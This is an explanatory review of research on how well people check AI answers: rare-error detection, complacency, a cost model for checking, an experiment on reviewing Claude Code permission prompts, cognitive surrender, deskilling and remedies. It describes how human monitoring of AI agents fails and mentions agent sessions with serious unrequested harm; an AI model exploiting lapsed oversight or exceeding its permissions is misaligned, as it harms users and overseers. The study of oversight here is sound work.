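Rare events are also easy to miss in short tasks, a pattern called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a 2005 study in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

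Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe. Expert readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinical setting, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when a large share of the cases they read contained cancer.

In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players screened baggage for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Players had also seen fewer examples of the rarest items, so some may not have known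 what to look for.

If AI errors behave like these targets, they become harder to catch as they become rarer. At 97% accuracy, a person who checks answers at random and misses 30% of the errors they look at needs about 48 checks on average to catch one, compared with 33 if they missed none.

People seem to miss rare targets because they want more evidence before they report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare. Rarity had no consistent effect on their ability to tell targets from everything else.

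Suppose a baggage screener catches 84% of weapons and wrongly stops 16% of harmless bags. If the screener demands more evidence before stopping a bag, those rates could fall to 50% and 2%, with no change in eyesight. If 10 of 1,000 bags contain a weapon, the screener's mistakes fall from about 160 to 25, but missed weapons rise from about two to five. Demanding more evidence is sensible if all mistakes are equally bad, but dangerous if a missed weapon is much worse than a delayed passenger.

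The prevalence effect can therefore be useful, but people don't seem to choose it, and they find it hard to stop. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts to remove it, including making people wait before answering and using eye trackers to show them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at.

Becker and colleagues had more success when they planted extra targets among the images. In one experiment, students looked for either a T or an O among similar letters, and the benefit depended on how often the planted target matched the real one. If this carries over to AI, someone who has recently caught a chatbot inventing a citation may watch for more invented citations and miss a real citation that doesn't support the claim.

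Feedback can make the prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Ground-truth feedback therefore has a drawback, even though it helped the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments recognize a bad advisor. When an AI is nearly always right, nearly all the feedback gives people a reason to check less.

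Most AI users get much less feedback than participants in the laboratory studies did, so the laboratory figures may exaggerate the effect of rare errors on them. In some tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback, the opposite happens, and people start to include borderline cases in a category as it becomes rarer. A user who rarely sees a serious error might therefore become fussier about small ones.

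The size of the effect is uncertain for other reasons too. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, possibly because studies with weak results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues could get usable data for fewer than half of the comparisons that qualified. The experiments they combined were visual searches, mostly for a target that people could recognize, whereas a false sentence in a chatbot's answer may look like the true ones.

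### Complacency

In Mackworth's test, people only had to watch the pointer. Most people who use automation have other work, and they may stop monitoring it closely because it seems to work well. Researchers call this complacency. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as when a programmer answers email while approving an AI agent's commands. Like automation bias, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

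It is often sensible to shift attention from a machine that works to a task that needs it. Romeo and Conti trace some automation bias to the limits of attention and memory, and some to people's tendency to save mental effort. They also cite an earlier review which found that more accurate automation can increase people's trust and so make automation bias more likely. When someone approves a bad answer, an observer usually can't tell whether that person's attention lapsed or they had decided that close reading wasn't worthwhile.

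### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* tested whether people make less effort when their AI is better. In the experiment, 181 professional recruiters each screened 44 applications for a software job and decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematical skills, so every decision had a correct answer.

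Some recruiters worked alone. Others saw recommendations from an AI described as right in about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of cases. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback on each decision. For the rest, recruiters got no feedback but could earn a bonus for accuracy.

Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent about 20 seconds on each application, about the same as those without AI, while those with the 75% accurate AI spent about ten seconds longer. Recruiters with the more accurate AI also followed its recommendations more often, about 74% of the time compared with 53% for those with the less accurate one.

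Dell'Acqua argues that a better AI can therefore lead to worse decisions, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Recruiters were right about 74% of the time with the better AI and 75% with the worse one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Recruiters with the worse AI had a clearer advantage on a ten-point scale that also counted their confidence, but even that result was borderline.

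Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that the better AI would have scored 85% by itself. Recruiters lowered that to 74% by overruling it. Without AI they were right only about 72% of the time, so working harder was unlikely to help much. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was almost always correct followed it only about 85% of the time, which lowered their accuracy by roughly 15 points. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the AIs differed in several ways. For example, the better one was described as making "a few mistakes" and the worse one "some mistakes". It is therefore unclear which difference the recruiters responded to.

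The experiment is decent evidence that people make less effort when they believe their AI is better, but it doesn't show that the extra effort would have been worthwhile. Dell'Acqua also attributes the reduced effort to choice rather than attention. In the paper's mathematical model, people examine a case themselves only if the chance that the AI is wrong is high enough to justify the effort. They always check a useless AI and have no need to check a perfect one, so the most errors get through when the AI is somewhere in between. The model assumes that a person who makes the effort is always right, which was far from true of the recruiters.

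### When a check pays for itself

The same reasoning gives a simple rule for when to check an AI answer. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check finds the error, L is the loss from accepting it, and c is the cost of the check.

Suppose a check finds 80% of errors and takes $4 of someone's time, and a missed error costs $200. Checking saves money if more than 2.5% of answers are wrong. If the check needs an expert and costs $40, it saves money only if more than 25% are wrong. People who check less as AI answers become harder to verify may therefore be responding sensibly to the higher cost.

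The table shows what happens as the AI improves if each check costs $4. The expected cost includes the check and the errors that get through.

| Answers that are wrong | Expected cost per answer if checked | Expected cost per answer if not checked | Errors accepted per 100 answers if checked | Errors accepted per 100 answers if not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $8.00 | $20.00 | 2 | 10 |
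| 3% | $5.20 | $6.00 | 0.6 | 3 |
| 2% | $4.80 | $4.00 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 1% | $4.40 | $2.00 | 0.2 | 1 |

A user whose AI is wrong 10% of the time should check every answer, at an expected cost of $8 each. Once the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, the user can stop checking, and the expected cost falls to $2. The user also accepts half as many errors as before, so checking less is a clear improvement.

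But accepted errors don't fall steadily as the error rate drops from 10% to 1%. When the rate falls from 3% to 2%, it becomes cheaper for the user to stop checking. Their expected cost drops from $5.20 to $4.00, but the errors they accept more than triple, from 0.6 to 2 per 100 answers. By the test of accepted errors, this user has failed to keep pace, even though the AI has improved and the user has acted sensibly.

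Checking less as errors become rarer is fine if the user bears the whole loss, because the time saved is worth more than the extra errors cost, but not if someone else bears it. Suppose a professional reviewer would lose only $20 of the $200, and a client would lose the rest. The reviewer gains from checking only when more than 25% of answers are wrong, although checking would benefit the two of them overall whenever more than 2.5% are wrong. A hired judge who has no use for the answers may lose nothing by accepting a wrong one, unless the employer checks the judge's work.

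People also rarely know the error rate, and they stop learning about it once they stop checking. Suppose a user wants to be 95% sure that fewer than 2.5% of answers are wrong. If checks catch 80% of errors, the user would need to check about 150 answers without finding an error, which would cost about $600. Few people will do that, especially if a new version of the AI may arrive in a few months. They are more likely to rely on a general impression that the answers have been fine, which counts every error they missed as a correct answer.

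### Rare errors with large losses

Some errors are worth checking for even if they almost never happen. If an answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and the error would cost $20,000, a $4 check that finds 80% of such errors prevents an average of $16 in losses.

It is hard to know which answers carry this risk. Suppose one answer in 100 does, and each of the other 99 has a 1% chance of causing a $200 loss. Checking the dangerous answer gains the user $12 on average, but checking the other 99 loses an average of $2.40 each, or about $238 in total. The user should therefore check only the dangerous answer, but must be able to identify it.

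This can be easier than spotting an error, because the stakes are often clear from the question. The patient asking about Paxlovid and verapamil may not know whether the answer is right, but does know that it concerns two medicines. The stakes are also clear when the question is about a court filing or a large payment. Other risks are less obvious. Someone who asks how to clean a bathroom may not expect a dangerous answer, but following advice to mix bleach with an ammonia cleaner would produce toxic gas.

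Even a user who chooses the right answer to check may check it badly. The chance of finding an error is fixed in the formula, but the prevalence effect suggests that it falls as errors become rarer. If the user would find only 15% of these errors instead of 80%, the check is worth $3 and no longer pays for itself. A quick, inattentive check can therefore waste time even when the stakes are high.

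### Approving a coding agent's commands

Programmers who use AI agents face this problem many times a day. An agent may ask permission before each command. Almost every request is harmless, but one could delete a database.

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how well people review permission requests in Claude Code. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm.

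Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the dangerous command. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The drop looks like a vigilance decrement, but it explains only a small part of the failure, because testers also missed about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. The drop may also have other causes. Fifty harmless prompts are good evidence that the next one will be harmless, so a rational tester would also relax. The testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the beginning. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared.

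The testers also had little to lose, since the code wasn't theirs. The formula predicts that people won't check at all if a mistake has no consequences for them. Developers working on their own projects have more reason to read the prompts and might catch more.

Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. The 97% approval rate for permission prompts doesn't prove that users are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were safe. The number of users who avoid the prompts altogether is more revealing. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have used a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips the checks. These users may still supervise Claude in other ways, since experienced users also interrupt it more often.

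Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. These rates are consistent with the experiment's results, but flagged sessions are unusual, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't measure how well they distinguished harmful commands from harmless ones. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, the rate at which users refuse permission prompts in general, then they refused harmful commands only about 11 percentage points more often.

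Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. It published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and it benefits if Claude can work longer without interruption. The vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which gives some protection against bias, but Anthropic designed the comparison. The test may also have been unusually hard on people, because it measured how they responded to a single surprise in work they had little reason to care about.

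People are much more critical of Claude's plans, rejecting 39% of them compared with 3% of permission requests. A rejection doesn't always mean that they found an error, since they may want something different. A plan may cover hours of work, so a minute spent reading it can save a lot of time. Users also object to plans often enough to have reason to keep checking them.

Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live product. This follows from the formula, since the harm from a bad change there can far outweigh the time it takes to read a command. But users have to notice when a command makes such a change, and then read it more carefully than most of the testers did.

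## How does relying on AI change people's own judgment?

Skipping a check does little harm if the person can still make one when it matters, but relying on AI may weaken the judgment that checking requires. While using an AI, many people adopt its answers and are overconfident in the results. There is less evidence of lasting damage to their judgment. The randomized experiments mostly tested students or people doing short online tasks, and the best-known study of experienced professionals has a weaker design.

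### Adopting the AI's answer

In a famous puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, though ten cents comes to mind at once. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave seven puzzles of this kind to 1,372 people across three experiments. Most participants could consult ChatGPT inside the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

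In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. People who had it got 71% right when it was correct and 31.5% right when it was faulty. They consulted it on only about half of the puzzles, but when they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its faulty ones. That difference of about 13 points, their discrimination, was much the same as in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues.

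The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those who were hurried got 71% right when the chatbot was correct and 12% when it was faulty. Unhurried people got 47% right without the chatbot, so a correct chatbot more than made up for the lack of time.

Having the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77 out of 100 with it and 65 without. Accuracy rose much less, from 46% to about 51%, because the chatbot was wrong about half the time. Confidence did not fall detectably among people who had received more faulty answers.

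### Surrender or reasonable trust

Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person gives a tool part of a task but keeps control of the reasoning. For example, a patient is offloading if they ask a chatbot for the known side effects of verapamil, then compare them with the warnings on the Paxlovid label. If they instead ask whether the two drugs are safe together, and take both because the chatbot says yes, they have surrendered. This is so even if the chatbot is right, because surrender depends on how much the person scrutinizes the answer.

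Shaw and Nave inferred that scrutiny from whether people consulted the chatbot and how they answered the puzzles. When someone consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, the researchers counted following it as surrender and overriding it with the correct answer as offloading. By this measure, 73% of such cases were surrender and 20% offloading. In the rest, people rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the puzzle wrong.

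These labels fit the definitions poorly. Someone who dismissed the chatbot and solved the puzzle alone has hardly offloaded anything. Someone who thought hard but still chose the tempting wrong answer would count as having surrendered, because the faulty chatbot gave the same answer. This may have happened often, since people without the chatbot got more than half of the puzzles wrong.

By a rough calculation, only about a third of the wrong answers people adopted from the faulty chatbot replaced one they would have got right. The chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points overall, but people consulted it on only 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong. If it had no effect on the others, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the puzzles where they consulted it. People followed its wrong answer on 80% of those, and 27 is about a third of 80.

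Trusting the chatbot was also reasonable, since participants had no reason to suspect that someone had tampered with ChatGPT. A correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points and a faulty one lowered it by 14, so access would help overall as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational".

The best evidence for surrender is Shaw and Nave's finding that people rejected many more faulty AI answers when they earned money for being right and learned the result after each puzzle. At least some of the people who got neither could therefore probably have caught the mistakes, but didn't try hard enough. People who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow its faulty answers, while those who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to.

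Still, people who don't try very hard at an unpaid puzzle may be trusting the AI reasonably. A better test would record people's own answers first. Jones and colleagues did this and found that many students abandoned a correct answer they had felt almost certain about. But those students changed their minds after talking with the AI for up to five minutes, so it may have persuaded them instead of replacing their thinking. Shaw and Nave's experiments show that people's accuracy rises and falls with the AI's, but not how much of this comes from a failure to think.

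### Losing "I don't know"

For the patient with two prescriptions, "I don't know" is a useful conclusion because it leads to a call to the pharmacist. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still reach that conclusion when an AI offers an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer.

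In the experiment with the largest difference of the five, people declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time when they could ask one. In the other four, people who weren't paid for accuracy declined 17% to 36% of the time without AI and 1% to 6% of the time with it. The effect was just as strong when the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in a search summary. Small payments for accuracy restored only a little of people's willingness to decline.

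In the unpaid groups, accuracy fell from about 27% without AI to 9% with it. Yet confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100 in the one experiment that measured it. In another experiment, people using AI gave other responses in place of "I don't know".

| Out of 100 questions, without payment for accuracy | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 32 | 2 |
| Answered correctly | 28 | 11 |
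| Answered wrongly | 40 | 87 |

The number of correct answers fell, which would not have happened if people had used the AI only to fill gaps in their knowledge. Some people must have abandoned an answer they knew, or asked the AI before trying to remember.

Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately asked questions that their AI, a model called Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. The questions were about details too minor to appear in much online text. From the second experiment on, the AI showed people answers that the researchers had recorded earlier. Because the answers were nearly always wrong, the researchers could show that merely being offered an answer makes people commit to it, even when it is false and they could have declined. If the AI had been reliable, people who stopped saying "I don't know" would often just have learned the answer.

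The design can't show how much AI lowers accuracy in ordinary use, because the fall to 9% depended on the researchers' choice of questions and model. Three stronger models often answered five of the six questions correctly. Whether people stop declining to answer to the same extent when the AI is usually right is also untested. They may well, and would usually be better off for it.

The design also doesn't prove that participants behaved unreasonably. They didn't know that the AI was unreliable, and someone who has just read that a cartoon turtle is green has some reason to answer "green". The researchers counted even a hesitant "green?" as an answer, so a person who thought "the AI says green, but I can't confirm it" would look the same as one who simply believed it. The first person might still check before doing anything important. But the high average confidence suggests that few people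 had such doubts.

### Overrating the result

People also misjudge how well they have done with AI's help. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024, *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*) gave 246 people 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each one. Participants scored about three points higher than people in an earlier study who had worked alone. But they thought they had got 17 problems right when they had got about 13, according to Dolan (2025, *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*).

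A second experiment with 452 people added a group without AI and offered a bonus for estimating one's score accurately. People with AI still overestimated their scores. The weakest performers overrated themselves the most without AI, but strong and weak performers did so by similar amounts with it. Good reasoners normally have a better idea of how they did, and they seem to have lost some of that advantage when using AI.

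Someone who thinks they made three mistakes on 20 problems, when they really made seven, will see less reason to check. Participants with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their scores less accurately.

An estimate of 17 may mean that people trust ChatGPT too much, without thinking any better of themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of this research, suggests that people do take some credit, because they judge their ability by the quality of the finished work. It also describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI expressed, and the effect continued after the AI was gone.

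People may also overrate what they can do alone. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), learners tend to overestimate their understanding when they practice with help they won't have on the test. The paper cites a study in which students practiced with unrestricted access to a language model, did worse on a later exam without it, and did not recognize the decline.

### After the AI is gone

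*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI help leaves people worse off by withdrawing it without warning. In two experiments, people worked on fraction problems for about ten minutes, and about half, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had each solution. Everyone was then given three more problems to do without AI. A third experiment did the same with reading comprehension. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

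| Final three problems | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but almost anyone could solve three with the AI's help. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 who had it, so more weak performers remained in the AI group. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI appeared, and the researchers used that test to decide whom to exclude. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could easily be due to chance.

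The loss was concentrated among people who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. In the second experiment, they solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%. The two groups had done about equally well beforehand. But people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so other differences between the groups may explain the gap.

Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison. People who copied answers also got less practice with fractions than people who worked the answers out themselves. Some may simply have resented losing a tool that had been doing the work, and they faced no penalty for skipping. The researchers tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect would last until the next day.

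Other randomized experiments followed students for longer. Koch describes one by Bastani and colleagues, in which nearly a thousand students practiced mathematics over a school term. Those with a standard GPT-4 assistant did 48% better than other students during practice, but 17% worse when they later worked without it. A version designed to protect learning largely avoided this later deficit. Liu and colleagues report that in *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, university students who had studied with ChatGPT did worse on a test after 45 days than those who had studied without it.

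These experiments are good evidence that AI can prevent students from learning a skill, but weaker evidence that people lose skills they already have. The participants also didn't have to catch an AI's mistakes, although someone who can't solve a problem alone will usually find it harder to notice a wrong solution.

### Doctors without their AI

The best-known evidence on experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible polyps on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centers in Poland that began using such a system in late 2021. After that, the centers turned the AI on or off depending on the date of the examination.

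The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed them, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

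This fits the idea that doctors had come to depend on the AI to direct their attention. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. The later patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered the rate because adenomas are less common in younger people, but more of them were men, which should have raised it because men have more adenomas. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for differences they hadn't recorded.

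It is also unclear how much harm resulted. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same, and doctors found six cancers before and eight afterward. Advanced adenomas and cancers are both rare, so a study of this size could easily miss a real change.

If the decline is real, trials may also have overstated AI's benefit. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomized trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by an average of about eight percentage points. If the doctors in those trials examined patients both with and without AI, using it may have made them less attentive without it, which would have inflated the difference.

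The evidence is mixed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results "a reassuring signal". Doctors might learn from an AI that keeps pointing out what they have missed, so its effect on their judgment may depend on how closely they look before the AI points anything out.

### Judging news with AI's help

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a smaller study, is more directly relevant to skepticism because it measured how well people recognize falsehoods. Over a month, 67 people classified news headlines with images as real or fake, discussed their judgments with an AI, then classified new items alone. Their accuracy was 21% higher on average with the AI's help, but by the fourth week their unassisted accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start.

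The AI may have encouraged people to wait for its verdict instead of learning to reach their own. *Althea* (2026), which presents an AI fact-checking system, likewise asks whether its own system teaches people to check facts or only to accept its verdicts.

The decline is the difference between people's scores at the beginning and end of the month, so harder items or boredom could explain part of it. Its size is also uncertain because the study had only 67 participants. Still, the result deserves attention because the AI helped people with the same skill they would need to judge its answers.

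### What surveys can't show

Two widely cited surveys link AI use to weaker critical thinking. Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of generative AI use from 319 knowledge workers. According to Koch's summary, workers who trusted AI more put less effort into critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities put in more. Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, found that people who used AI more tended to score lower on critical thinking.

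Neither survey can show that AI caused a decline, because people who dislike hard thinking may already use AI more. Shaw and Nave found that frequent users of their chatbot enjoyed hard thinking slightly less than those who rarely used it, and the experiment was far too short to have changed their personalities.

Comparing the reasoning scores of daily AI users with everyone else's can be misleading, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 100 people who enjoy hard thinking average 80 points on a reasoning test, and 20 of them use AI every day. Another 100 people who don't enjoy it average 60 points, and 60 of them use AI every day. Daily users will average 65 points and everyone else about 73, even if AI has had no effect on anybody.

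The type of work could also explain the pattern Lee and colleagues found. A worker may trust AI with routine emails and think little about them because they are easy and unimportant, without having lost any ability. To show a decline in ability, researchers need to measure the same people more than once, preferably alongside similar people who don't use AI.

Questionnaires can also miss people who have stopped questioning an AI, as Kubsch warned. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, survey questions with fixed answers failed to detect this surrender. Only when students described their experiences in their own words did they say that they had given up judging what the AI was doing. Some felt disconnected from their work. They also described trying to regain control, for example by having the AI work in small steps that they could test.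 Such accounts can't show how common surrender is or whether it does lasting harm.

### When offloading removes the means to check

People have long worried about mental aids. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates tells of a king who fears that writing will make people forgetful. The king may have been right, but few people would give up writing for a better memory. Phone reminders and calculators have also let people neglect some skills and spend the effort on something better.

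*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) argues that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines saved people a lot of effort without the loss of knowledge it found with generative AI. It attributes the difference to the older tools leaving the reasoning to the student. But Liu and colleagues cite studies in which people who used simpler aids also did worse once they lost them. People accepted such losses with the older tools because the benefits were larger.

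That is a good defense of most offloading, including much AI use. A calculator almost never makes a mistake, so forgetting long division does little harm. A driver who can't read a map still finds out whether the navigation system worked, because they either arrive or get lost. The defense fails when a tool makes serious mistakes that nothing else will reveal in time, and using the tool erodes the skill people need to find them.

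Colonoscopy may be such a case, because if the AI fails to mark a polyp, the patient depends on a doctor who can spot it without help. Bainbridge described the same problem in automated factories, where operators lose their skill when a machine does the work but must still take over when it fails. A programmer who no longer reads code closely may be unable to find a security hole that an AI has left. A hired judge who relies on a chatbot to assess answers could lose the same kind of skill, though none of these studies tested hired judges.

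Checking also becomes less worthwhile as people lose skill. In the earlier example, a $4 check that found 80% of errors, each costing $200, saved money if more than 2.5% of answers were wrong. If the user's skill declines and the check finds only 40% of errors, it saves money only if more than 5% of answers are wrong. A user whose AI is wrong 3% of the time would then save money by not checking, but would lose more practice. If Liu and colleagues are right that instant answers make unaided work feel harder, checking will also seem to take more effort.

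This decline isn't inevitable. Some checks don't require the skill that the AI has replaced, as when a programmer runs a test or a patient calls a pharmacist. People who regularly look for an AI's mistakes also get practice at finding them. And many users never had the skill. The patient asking about Paxlovid and verapamil, for example, never knew pharmacology and needs a pharmacist who has kept that knowledge.

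Trainees may be at greater risk than experienced professionals. The Polish doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, so they had learned to find polyps long before the AI arrived. A doctor who trains with the AI always on may never learn to find them without it. No study could compare that doctor's work before and after AI, because there would be no earlier work.

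## What makes people check AI answers better?

A good remedy for overreliance makes people accept fewer wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. Many experiments can't test for this because their AI is always wrong, so anything that makes people reject more of its answers looks like an improvement. The remedies that do well by this standard mostly make errors easier to see, or give people a reason to look for errors they were already able to find.

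### Pay and feedback

The biggest improvement came in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, in which 450 people solved reasoning puzzles with an optional chatbot. About half earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. The rest got neither the bonus nor the feedback.

When people who received pay and feedback consulted the chatbot, they accepted 58% of its wrong answers, compared with 80% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, 92% versus 88%. The gap between their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was therefore about 35 points, compared with 8 in the other group.

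Pay and feedback suited these puzzles because many people could evidently find the answer by trying harder. Everyone tried one puzzle without the chatbot, and people with pay and feedback got it right 64% of the time, compared with 42% for the others. A bonus would not help the patient with two prescriptions work out what Paxlovid does to verapamil. Even with pay and feedback, people got only 46% of puzzles right when the chatbot was faulty, so they would have done better without it.

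Shaw and Nave combined pay with feedback, so they can't tell which one mattered. Marcoccia and colleagues tested pay alone in three of their experiments on film details. People gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Among people with access to the AI, pay raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points in each experiment. When consulting the AI was optional, people who were paid did so less often. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, but pay still raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%, so people must have overridden advice they had already seen.

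That AI was almost always wrong, though, so people could have improved their scores by ignoring all its answers. These experiments show that a small payment makes people rely less on AI, but not that it makes them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

### The effort of rejecting an answer

A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference in a much larger experiment. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people online to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Each person saw ten tables and could accept the AI's figure or flag it as wrong. The task resembles the work of hired judges, whom AI developers often pay to correct machine-made labels.

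The researchers randomly varied whether people could earn the bonus, whether the AI's first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether people who flagged an error also had to type in the correct figure. Only the typing requirement made a difference. People who had to type a correction flagged fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones.

Typing a number takes a few seconds, but only people who report an error have to do it. Many workplaces have the same imbalance. A programmer can approve a colleague's code with one click but has to explain a rejection. An employer could let reviewers flag an error with one click and have someone else correct it, or could also make reviewers who accept an answer do some work, such as marking where the figure appears in the table.

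Contrary to their expectations, Beck and colleagues found that three wrong figures at the start didn't make people more careful with the rest. This fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that people who resist an AI's bad arguments don't become warier of it unless something confirms that the AI was wrong.

*Bias in the Loop* reports that people's attitudes toward AI, measured in a separate survey a week earlier, predicted performance better than age or any other demographic factor. Skeptics caught errors more reliably and were more accurate overall. In the search button experiment by Yazan and colleagues, distrust helped when the chatbot was wrong but hurt when it was right. The results probably differ because participants in *Bias in the Loop* could check their suspicions against the original table, while a web search often repeated the chatbot's mistake. Neither team could assign people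 their attitudes, so skeptics may also have been more careful workers for other reasons.

### Warnings

Most chatbots display a notice that they can make mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. An AI's answer appeared above each sample. It was right for 50 samples and wrong for the other ten, which all had the same 60–40 mix of colors. People could see the correct answer for themselves, and in the third experiment a group without AI misjudged those ten samples only 4% of the time.

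In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong followed its bad advice 13% of the time, compared with 29% for those who read nothing about its accuracy. A third group read that 80% of the recommendations were correct and followed the bad advice 20% of the time. The difference between the two wordings could easily be due to chance.

In the second experiment, half of the 198 participants received a more general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The warning reduced acceptance of bad advice from about 30% to 17%. In the third experiment, which repeated this test with 243 people, including the group without AI, the warning had almost no effect while the AI was on.

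The table compares these results with those for pay and feedback. For the warnings, the AI's right answers were for samples with the opposite 60–40 mix, which should have been about equally hard to judge.

| Remedy | Wrong answers accepted, without and with the remedy | Right answers accepted, without and with the remedy | Discrimination, without and with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay and feedback (Shaw and Nave) | 80% → 58% | 88% → 92% | 8 → 35 points |
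| "20% wrong" (Vicente and Matute, first experiment) | 29% → 13% | 95% → 93% | 66 → 80 points |
| General warning (second experiment) | 30% → 17% | 94% → 94% | 64 → 77 points |
| General warning (third experiment) | 35% → 32% | 97% → 95% | 62 → 63 points |

The warnings that worked made people reject very little good advice. But the same general warning worked in one experiment and not in another, so its real effect is probably smaller than the experiment where it worked suggests. The main problem wasn't that people didn't know the AI could be wrong. The students who read nothing about its accuracy followed its bad advice more than anyone else, even though they later guessed that it had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true figure of 17%.

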